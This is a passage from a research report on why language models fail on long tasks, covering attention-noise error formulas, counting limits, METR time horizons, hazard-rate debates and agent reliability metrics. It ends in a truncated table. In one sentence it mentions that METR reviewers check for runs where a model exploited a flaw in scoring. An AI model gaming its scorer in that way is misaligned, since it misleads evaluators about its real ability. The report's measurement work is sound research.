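3. The whole answer is correct only if the largest error in the run stays below τ. Raju and Netrapalli work with the largest error because the errors at different tokens are not independent. The same slightly wrong settings apply throughout.
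4. Only a few wrong tokens are close competitors of the right one, so the largest error can point in only a small number of directions, *q*. Across different problems, its size in each direction follows a bell curve centred on zero.
5. The longer the task, the more irrelevant tokens contribute to the error. Because the same few digits keep recurring, their contributions tend to add up instead of cancelling out. The typical error then grows in proportion to the length *c*, and its variance is σ²*c*².

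The chance of a fully correct answer is the chance that the squared errors in all *q* directions sum to less than τ². This gives

accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q* / (2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2), where *r* = *q*σ²/τ².

Here Γ is the gamma function, and γ(*x*, *y*) is the integral of *t*^(*x* − 1) *e*^(−*t*) from 0 to *y*. The ratio γ(*x*, *y*)/Γ(*x*) is between 0 and 1. The parameter *r* measures how large the noise is relative to the threshold, and *q* controls the shape of the curve.

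When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²)).

With *r* = 0.0001 and a length of 100, *rc*² is 1, so accuracy is 1 − *e*^(−1), or 63%. The table compares this model with one in which every step has the same independent chance of error, chosen to give the same accuracy at length 50.

| Length | Accumulating error (*q* = 2, *r* = 0.0001) | Constant independent errors |
|---|---|---|
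| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 96% |
| 200 | 22% | 93% |
| 400 | 6% | 86% |

The model's performance falls sharply when noise that has been growing all along becomes large enough to change a token. Someone who tested the model only up to length 50 would miss this and expect it to do well at 200.

A larger *q* makes accuracy fall more steeply as length increases. Raju and Netrapalli estimate *q* at about 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of their tasks. With their fitted values, the formula predicts that Flash's accuracy falls from 99% at length 70 to 8% at length 140, while Pro's falls from 94% to 66%. A sudden collapse alone therefore does not show that a model has reached a fixed limit.

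In this model, "random" refers to how the error vector varies from one problem to another, which the bell curve describes. The prompt and the text so far fully determine the vector, so two attempts at the same problem may fail in the same way. This fits the finding that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed on the puzzles at temperature zero.

### Where the formula fits and where it fails

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with thinking enabled, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of multiplications and additions, a dynamic-programming problem, the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplication by a fixed four-digit number. For most lengths, each model received 200 prompts.

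The formula closely matched the measured accuracy in most cases, while assuming a constant, independent error rate did not. Dziri and colleagues had already used the dynamic-programming and multiplication tasks. Raju and Netrapalli included pseudocode for dynamic programming and a method for multiplication, so that a model could not fail because it lacked an algorithm.

Their version of the Tower of Hanoi also gave the model a rule for finding each move. It used ten disks with shuffled labels, so a memorised list of moves would not help, and the model had to write only the first *c* moves. The fitted values imply that DeepSeek-R1 succeeded half the time at about 37 moves, Flash at about 69 and Pro at about 130. By the same formula, DeepSeek-R1 would get 255 moves right well under 1% of the time. Yet when Shojaee and colleagues gave it ordinary 8-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, it solved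 18% of them. Memorised solutions may have helped it there, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was switching between methods for numbers of different lengths. When they prescribed one method and made Pro write out each stage, its accuracy followed the formula's curve. The formula also made smaller errors, such as overestimating Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists.

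A good fit doesn't establish that attention noise is the cause. Raju and Netrapalli did not measure attention inside any of the models, and a formula with two adjustable parameters can follow many falling curves. It is also doubtful that *q* counts the plausible wrong tokens. That count should depend mainly on the task, but on the chain of multiplications and additions *q* was 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0 for Pro.

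An attempt to reduce the noise provides better evidence. If models struggle to pick out the right digit among many similar ones, labelling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labelled each digit with its place, and then multiply the polynomials. The fitted length at which Flash succeeded half the time rose from about 8 digits to about 17, compared with about 12 for Pro without the labels. The new prompt also told Flash to check certain stages and write out more intermediate results, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

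### How much longer a less noisy model could work

In this formula, accuracy depends on *r* and *c* only through *rc*², so the length a model can manage at a given accuracy is proportional to 1/√*r*. With *q* = 2, the 50% length is about 120 when *r* is 0.0001 and about 380 when *r* is 0.00001, so cutting *r* to a tenth multiplies the length by only 3.2. If errors are independent and their rate is constant, cutting the per-step error rate to a tenth multiplies the length by ten.

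The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because *r* is proportional to the variance of the noise (the square of its typical size) and is not a per-step error rate. Halving the typical size cuts *r* to a quarter and doubles the length. How the length changes as models improve then depends on how quickly training or extra parameters reduce the noise, which nobody has measured.

The square root also depends on assuming that errors fully reinforce one another. If they were unrelated and partly cancelled, the variance would grow in proportion to *c* instead of *c*², and the length would be proportional to 1/*r*. Raju and Netrapalli found that this version fitted their data equally well, but they preferred the *c*² version because it gave smaller values of *q*, which they found easier to interpret. The best average fit was between the two, where cutting *r* to a tenth would multiply the length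 by about 4.7.

### Counting identical symbols

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) describes a failure that looks more like a fixed limit. Dai and Fan gave more than 100 model variants rows of identical items, such as the letter *a* repeated with commas between, and asked how many items each row contained. Each round used 16 rows with random lengths in a set range, and the rows got longer each round as long as the error stayed below 5%. A model's counting capacity is the length at which it begins to fail consistently.

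Every model had such a capacity, and it was always far below the amount of text the model could accept. The counts were exact up to that length but often very wrong beyond it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000 even when the true count was far from them. About 5% of all outputs contained no valid number.

Dai and Fan concluded that models count with a limited set of internal states, much as a person counts on their fingers, and start guessing when the states run out. They did not see the pattern that occasionally skipping an item or counting one twice would produce, in which answers are off by one or two at first and drift further as the rows grow.

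In Gemma 3 27B, the correct count could be read from the network's internal activity until the model began making mistakes, at 27 items. Copying activity from a run with a different count into the middle layers changed the model's answer, so this activity helps to produce the count. Adjusting the activity did not reliably repair failed counts.

This evidence is more informative than the sharpness of the drop, which accumulated noise could also explain. But a model's capacity can depend on the input, since changing the repeated letter or the separator shifted it for several models. GPT-5.4 mini also counted less accurately when it had to solve a reasoning or coding problem at the same time, while unrelated text of the same length reduced its accuracy less. Newer models often had larger capacities, although *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* had reported little change between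 generations.

### Why reasoning helps less with counting

Reasoning versions of the models often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions, but their counting capacity was only slightly higher and sometimes lower. This seems to conflict with Xin's box puzzle and the running sum, where writing out the steps led to large gains.

The difference may lie in how easily a model can find its place. Each swap in the box puzzle names the boxes involved, and most entries in a list of words differ from their neighbours, so a model that has just written one step can use those details to find the next. In a row of 300 identical letters, nothing distinguishes the 150th from the 151st. To count them in writing, a model has to keep track of its position in the row, which it does badly. Dai and Fan deliberately left out distinguishing details, and they argue that extra reasoning cannot recover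 a count that the model lost while reading.

Serval's record-keeping test supports this explanation. Qwen3-8B kept a perfect count when no irrelevant text separated the records, and it wrote down each new total before the next record arrived.

Another of Dai and Fan's tests suggests that missing landmarks do not fully explain the failures. The models had to count only those records in which a key matched the innermost item of a nested path, so the records were not all alike. Even the best model became unreliable beyond 416 matches, and it failed in the same abrupt way.

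Dai and Fan's conclusion that current models cannot reliably execute even simple learned rules is too broad, given how many steps models can carry out when they record each result. Their findings apply better to tasks where a model has to keep a tally while reading, such as counting the entries in a long, uniform log file.

### What the architecture allows

Researchers have proved that a transformer with a chain of thought can carry out any algorithm, given enough room to write. In older proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time. This is slow for ordinary programs, which jump around in memory.

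*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gives a more efficient construction. It imitates the kind of machine textbook algorithms are written for, which can read or write any memory cell in one step. Whenever the program stores a value, the transformer writes the cell's address and the value into its chain of thought. To read a cell, it uses attention to find the latest entry with that address.

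If the program runs for *t* steps on an input of length *n*, each memory cell holds roughly *w* = log₂(*n* + *t*) bits. The chain of thought needs on the order of *tw*² tokens, or *tw* if the program does not multiply or divide. For a program of a million steps, *w* is about 20, so each step takes some constant times 400 tokens, or 20 without multiplication and division. Imitating a Turing machine instead could take on the order of *t*² tokens, or about a million per step.

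Proofs like this rule out the strong form of the claim about composition, at least for models that can write out their working. They are much weaker evidence about reliability, because this construction uses attention that ignores all but one token, which excludes the noise that Raju and Netrapalli think causes errors.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) studied transformers closer to real models, in which attention can spread over many tokens and the numbers inside the network are rounded. These transformers can still imitate a Turing machine without error, up to a length fixed in advance. The required depth and width of the network grow only with the logarithm of that length.

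Under their formula, raising the limit from a thousand steps to a million takes roughly twice the depth and width, and about eight times as many parameters. On Guo and colleagues' swapping puzzles, real language models with eight times as many parameters had a horizon only about 1.4 times as long. General models therefore fall far short of what networks of their size could do in principle. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that training may not find a solution even when a network can represent it.

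### A small network trained to run programs

Training can find such a solution in at least one case. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters to run programs in MicroPy, a small language they designed. MicroPy has only a few kinds of operation, such as looking up a variable or choosing a branch of an *if* statement, but it can express any computation.

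The network learned from randomly generated programs that each ran for at most 128 steps. It receives the program and its current state, and writes the next step. Whenever part of the calculation is complete, ordinary software deletes the intermediate work and keeps the result. The network never has to read more than 4,096 tokens at once.

Xu and colleagues then tested the network on programs written by people, which copied and flipped bits, added and multiplied binary numbers, and checked or solved small logic problems. The longest run took 7,552 steps, about 60 times the limit in training. The network got every token right in all 252 runs, a total of about 225,000 steps. If those steps were independent, its error rate per step would be below about one in 75,000, with 95% confidence.

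The runs reused the same few programs, so the steps were not independent, and the binary numbers had at most ten digits. Xu and colleagues trained only one network, and it works only with programs in its exact format, so it cannot follow a procedure described in English. The result shows that ordinary training can produce near-perfect execution in a transformer, but not that a general language model could do the same while also learning its other tasks.

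The network had two advantages over a general model. Its training covered every kind of step directly, and the software kept its context short. Mohsenvand's arithmetic model also had both advantages, so neither study can show which matters more.

To test the effect of a short context on its own, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic trial and error. Some wrote one continuous chain of thought, while others periodically replaced their working with a summary and continued from it. With summaries, small models reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size without summaries failed once the context passed a certain length. Making the network larger extended that length, but raising the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

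## What do time horizons on real tasks say about error rates?

In early 2025, the best model on a widely used set of software tasks had an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Models therefore now fail much less often per hour of human work. But nobody can convert these figures into an error rate per step, because many failures come from poor planning or missing knowledge, and a model may correct its mistakes before anyone scores the result.

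### How METR measures a time horizon

The figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR measures task length by the time a human expert needs, whereas the horizon length in earlier sections is a number of steps.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. Each model then attempts every task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited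 a flaw in the scoring.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks and on 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/β). A flatter curve has a smaller β, which puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% one.

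A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

### From one hour to a working week

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. It estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

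By early 2026, the tasks were becoming too easy for the newest models. METR's announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), which uses a larger task set, acknowledged that even this set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the set has few very long tasks and the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses.

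In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (Blockchain.News, 2026), citing a post by Ethan Mollick, gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), found that progress was making models harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month doubling time.

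The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

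Time horizon estimates also depend on the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

These figures all apply to self-contained tasks, mostly in software, with results that a program can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in those areas grew similarly but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

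Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart gives a misleading picture of real work. Naam compared 80% horizons, extrapolated to METR's scale from other benchmark scores, with the horizons OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR had not measured those horizons directly. But METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

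### Has the gap between 50% and 80% changed?

If every model's success rate fell with task length along a curve of the same shape, each model's 80% horizon would be the same fraction of its 50% horizon. This was roughly true at first. In METR's original data, the two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 213 and 212 days (Ord, 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about 25% of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

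Later models in 2025 had somewhat lower ratios. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for o3 as 20 minutes and 1 hour 32 minutes, a ratio of 22%, and for GPT-5 as 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 18%.

Zhao's fitted slopes for the newer task set give the ratios below. The models are in rough order of release, and the last two columns follow from the formula for the 80% horizon.

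| Model | 50% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.1 hours | 22% | 41 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 17% | 42 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 hours | 25% | 55 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 18% | 52 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | 13% | 129 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 14% | 63 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 10% | 68 minutes |

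From o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 3.5 times but the 80% horizon only 1.7 times. If these figures are right, the length of tasks that models complete fairly reliably has grown much more slowly than the length they complete half the time.

The evidence for a trend is suggestive at best. Zhao gives no intervals for the slopes and uses a somewhat different method from METR's. The figure for GPT-5.2 is also in the range that METR considers unreliable. On the original task set, Zhao's method gives GPT-5 a ratio of 29% instead of 17%, so the choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of model. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* also calls the trend in slopes noisy and says it became statistically significant across companies only with Claude Opus 4.5.

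Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours. If its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, as METR's warning suggests, the 80% horizon was no more than a fifth as long, which fits the lower ratios.

### A half-life for each model

Ord proposed that success falls with task length because a model has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work, known as a constant hazard rate. If so, the success rate halves each time the task lengthens by the model's 50% horizon, which is therefore its half-life. A model that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

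This is the constant-accuracy formula from earlier in the report, with human minutes in place of steps. The 80% horizon is therefore again about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, or half-life, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the half-life.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord considered the two figures close enough, given the noise. An exponential curve also fitted the data for six models about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord compared the curves by eye and called for a formal test.

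On this reading, a time horizon implies an error rate. A half-life of 59 minutes means an average of one failure per 85 minutes of human work. A half-life of 12 hours means one per 17 hours, and a half-life of 40 hours means one per 58 hours. Each of these failures ruins the task, so the rate excludes errors that the model corrects.

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If so, agents rarely recovered from mistakes. With horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If they doubled every 3.6 months, the delay would be just under two years.

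Human success rates did not fit the formula. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton published a blog post, *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, that replaced the exponential with a Weibull curve. This more flexible curve lets the hazard rise or fall:

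success rate = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ).

Here *s* sets the time scale and κ is the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, which gives Ord's exponential curve, and falls with time if κ is below 1. Zhao reports Hamilton's estimates of κ as about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. At these values, the hazard would drop by 35% for humans and by between 7% and 24% for the models each time the task length doubles.

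The human estimate agrees with what Ord had noticed. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.37 that passes through 50% at 1.5 hours gives a success rate of 22% at 12 hours.

Ord changed his mind the following month, writing in a February 2026 post that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their hazard declines as a task goes on. A model that survives the early part of a long task would then be increasingly likely to finish it. But anyone who needs high reliability would be worse off, because more of the failures would fall on short tasks.

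The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The last row uses METR's type of curve with the slope Zhao fitted for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 13 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 2 hours 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds |
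| Logistic in log time | 1 hour 1 minute | 18 seconds |

All four curves give the same 50% horizon, but their 80% horizons differ by a factor of about three and their 99% horizons by a factor of nearly 30. Ord's figure of one seventieth is therefore close to the optimistic end for a recent model. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

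### Why the curve can't show what happens within a task

METR's curve is based on different tasks at different lengths, but Hamilton's fits and Ord's revised view both treat it as if it followed one task from start to finish. In November 2026, Zhao showed that a falling hazard on such a curve can come entirely from differences between tasks.

Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard for a model, with a constant hazard of 0.5 per hour, and the other half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.05 per hour. For very short tasks, the average hazard is the mean of the two, 0.275 per hour.

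Among four-hour tasks, the model gets through *e*^(−2), or 14%, of the hard ones and *e*^(−0.2), or 82%, of the easy ones. Most of the runs still going at that point are on easy tasks, so the average hazard must give the easy tasks more weight:

(0.135 × 0.5 + 0.819 × 0.05) / (0.135 + 0.819) ≈ 0.11 per hour.

The hazard on the combined curve has fallen by more than half, even though the model is as likely to fail in the fourth hour of any given task as in the first. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Demographers have known for decades that the same effect occurs in populations, where the frailest members tend to die first.

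Zhao proves that if β is 1 or less, METR's curve is always compatible with a constant hazard on every task and, provided that tasks differ enough in difficulty, with a hazard that rises during each task. A Weibull fit with a shape parameter below 1 leaves the same possibilities open. More tasks of the same kind would make the curve more precise but could not show which explanation is right.

Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao also cites an analysis by Jonas Moss that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. In that analysis, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on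 whether it is based on success on a typical task or average success over all tasks.

### What repeated runs add

METR runs each task several times, so its data contain information that the curve leaves out. Two runs of the same task share that task's difficulty, so Zhao used how often both succeed to separate differences between tasks from changes in the hazard within a task.

In the example above, a single run has a 48% chance of succeeding on a four-hour task. The chance that two runs both succeed is the average of 0.135² and 0.819², or 34%, which is also the chance that a single run succeeds on an eight-hour task. These two chances are always equal when hazards are constant, because two runs carry the same total risk as one run of twice the length.

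The matching task is less than twice as long if the hazard rises during a task, because the cumulative risk doubles before the length does, and more than twice as long if the hazard falls. Zhao writes the ratio of the lengths as 2^(1/*k*), where *k* is the Weibull shape parameter within a task.

Zhao applied this test to METR's two public data sets, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above a factor of two, so the repeated runs give no evidence that hazards fall during a task. But the intervals are often wide, and Zhao calls this a failure to detect a falling hazard rather than evidence against one.

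On the older data set, the intervals for all five leading models lay entirely below two. GPT-5's factor was about 1.2, with an interval from 1.1 to 1.4. METR launched these runs at different times, so a temporary fault in the computer system could not have made a pair of them fail together. Taken at face value, the results contradict both Ord's original half-life and the falling hazard that replaced it.

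The newer data are less clear. Only five leading models had enough runs from different batches, and three of them had intervals entirely below two. Claude Opus 4.6 had a factor of about 1.5, with an interval from 1.2 to just over 2. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that people had timed, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below two.

Even a factor clearly below two has more than one explanation. The hazard may rise as a model works, perhaps because early mistakes lead to later ones. Or longer tasks may be harder per minute of human time, perhaps because they call for more specialised methods. The first explanation assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues for two more hours. This assumption can't be tested with METR's data, because no task appears at two lengths.

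Zhao suggests running models on progressively longer portions of the same task, and inserting errors to see how they affect later steps. Researchers have already done this for simple procedures. For example, Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate during a running sum even though every turn was equally hard. That makes a rising hazard plausible on real tasks, but there agents also get feedback from their tools and can go back to correct mistakes.

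The repeated runs also help show how much of METR's measure reflects random slips. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and each run failed by chance, a model that succeeded half the time would succeed twice in a row 25% of the time. Under the pattern METR describes for GPT-5, assuming even odds on the middle third of tasks, it would do so about 42% of the time. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases in METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

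Models therefore tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, more than random slips alone would predict. This suggests that failures come from missing knowledge or a poor approach, but it doesn't rule out execution errors. Under Raju and Netrapalli's account of attention noise, a model may well repeat a slip when given the same problem again.

### Why human minutes are not steps

A constant error rate per step would give a constant hazard per human minute only if the number of steps rose in proportion to human time. METR gives several reasons to doubt that it does. Agents take fewer actions than people because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A person may spend an hour reading documentation that a model already knows, and that hour adds hardly any steps for the model.

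The relationship also varies with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Rapid growth in the time horizon could partly reflect models passing through the range where difficulty barely rises, with no unusual drop in their error rates.

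METR's measure includes very few of the long repetitive procedures that the controlled experiments mainly study. METR leaves out work that people could easily split into independent pieces, so it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

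The two kinds of measure can give very different results for the same model. In Sinha and colleagues' single-reply test, GPT-5 could look up and add the values of 2,176 words correctly 80% of the time. A person who took five seconds for each lookup and addition would need about three hours to do this. METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon on software tasks at 25 minutes.

The difference makes sense if planning and knowledge limit models on METR's tasks more than execution does. A model that picks an unworkable design for a program will fail even if it writes every line as intended, and a model that doesn't know a particular attack on a cipher may never break it. But when METR announced the original results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it judged that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. Stringing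 actions together takes both planning and execution, and a pass-or-fail score doesn't show which of the two caused a failure.

An agent's time horizon can also lengthen because it repairs more of its mistakes, even if it makes them just as often, since METR scores a repaired mistake the same as one that never happened. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 100 actions and never repairs one. If its successor makes mistakes just as often but repairs half of them, it leaves a mistake unrepaired once in every 200 actions. Under a constant hazard, its time horizon is twice as long as the original agent's. If it repairs 90%, the horizon is ten times as long. Duan and colleagues found that agents corrected about half of their errors on desktop and web tasks, which suggests that such gains could be substantial.

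## Does consistency improve as fast as average accuracy?

On one set of business tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeds 58% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GPT-6 Astra is also about four times as likely to complete the same task in all 20 attempts. By contrast, a study of 15 earlier models found that accuracy rose steadily over two years while reliability improved only slightly. The results differ partly because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.2 are newer and partly because the researchers measure consistency differently.

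### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Another always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Both have an average accuracy of 90%. If each makes eight attempts at a task picked at random, the first has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding every time, and the second has a 90% chance.

Two measures capture this difference. Pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts at the same task, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) credits pass@*k* to work on code generation by Chen and colleagues in 2021, and pass^*k* to τ-bench, a customer-service test that Yao and colleagues released in 2024. The first agent above is less dependable than the second but has a higher pass@8, at almost 100% compared with 90%.

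*WRIT* (2026) gives a formula for estimating pass^*k* from a limited number of attempts. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, its score on that task is the number of ways to choose *k* successes from *c*, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With four successes in five attempts, four of the ten possible sets of three attempts contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

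The gap between pass@*k* and pass^*k* is a rough measure of how much execution errors lower a model's performance. A model that solves a task on some attempts must have the knowledge it needs, so its other attempts may have failed because it made execution errors or chose a worse plan.

### Twelve measures of reliability

The most detailed study of the trend is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University. It defines twelve metrics for four dimensions of reliability taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

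| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome; whether they use the same mix of actions; whether the actions come in the same order; how much cost and time vary |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail; when data formats or tool names change; when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration); whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (discrimination); the Brier score, which combines the two |
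| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules; how serious the harm is when it breaks them |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score). Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require research and tools. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

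According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times. Further runs used reworded instructions, changed data formats, or tools that had a 20% chance of failing. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose steadily with release date on both τ-bench and GAIA, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but their outcomes were not much more consistent. Most models handled tool failures well, but some still lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded.

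The project's *Key Findings* page, on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard website, shows the same contrast, with moderate gains in highly structured settings and very small ones on open-ended tasks. It also reports that agents tend to take similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more.

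### Consistent failure counts as consistency

For a task that an agent solves in a share *p* of its runs, Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as

(2*p* − 1)².

With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because a company can work around an agent that always fails on the same tasks but can't plan for one that fails on different tasks each time. But the score doesn't measure how well a model repeats its successes.

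Outcome consistency isn't quite independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. At an average accuracy *A*, it cannot be lower than (2*A* − 1)², because the average of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average. This minimum is 0.64 at 10% accuracy, zero at 50% and 0.64 at 90%. A weak model therefore scores well by failing at nearly everything, and it loses this advantage if its accuracy improves from 10% to 50%.

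On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmark page for GAIA, the least accurate agent got 12.9% of the answers right and the most accurate got 79.2%, yet both had an outcome consistency of 0.84. An agent can therefore be consistent while getting most answers wrong, which may also partly explain why small models look so consistent.

The scores below are for τ-bench and come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku.

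| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
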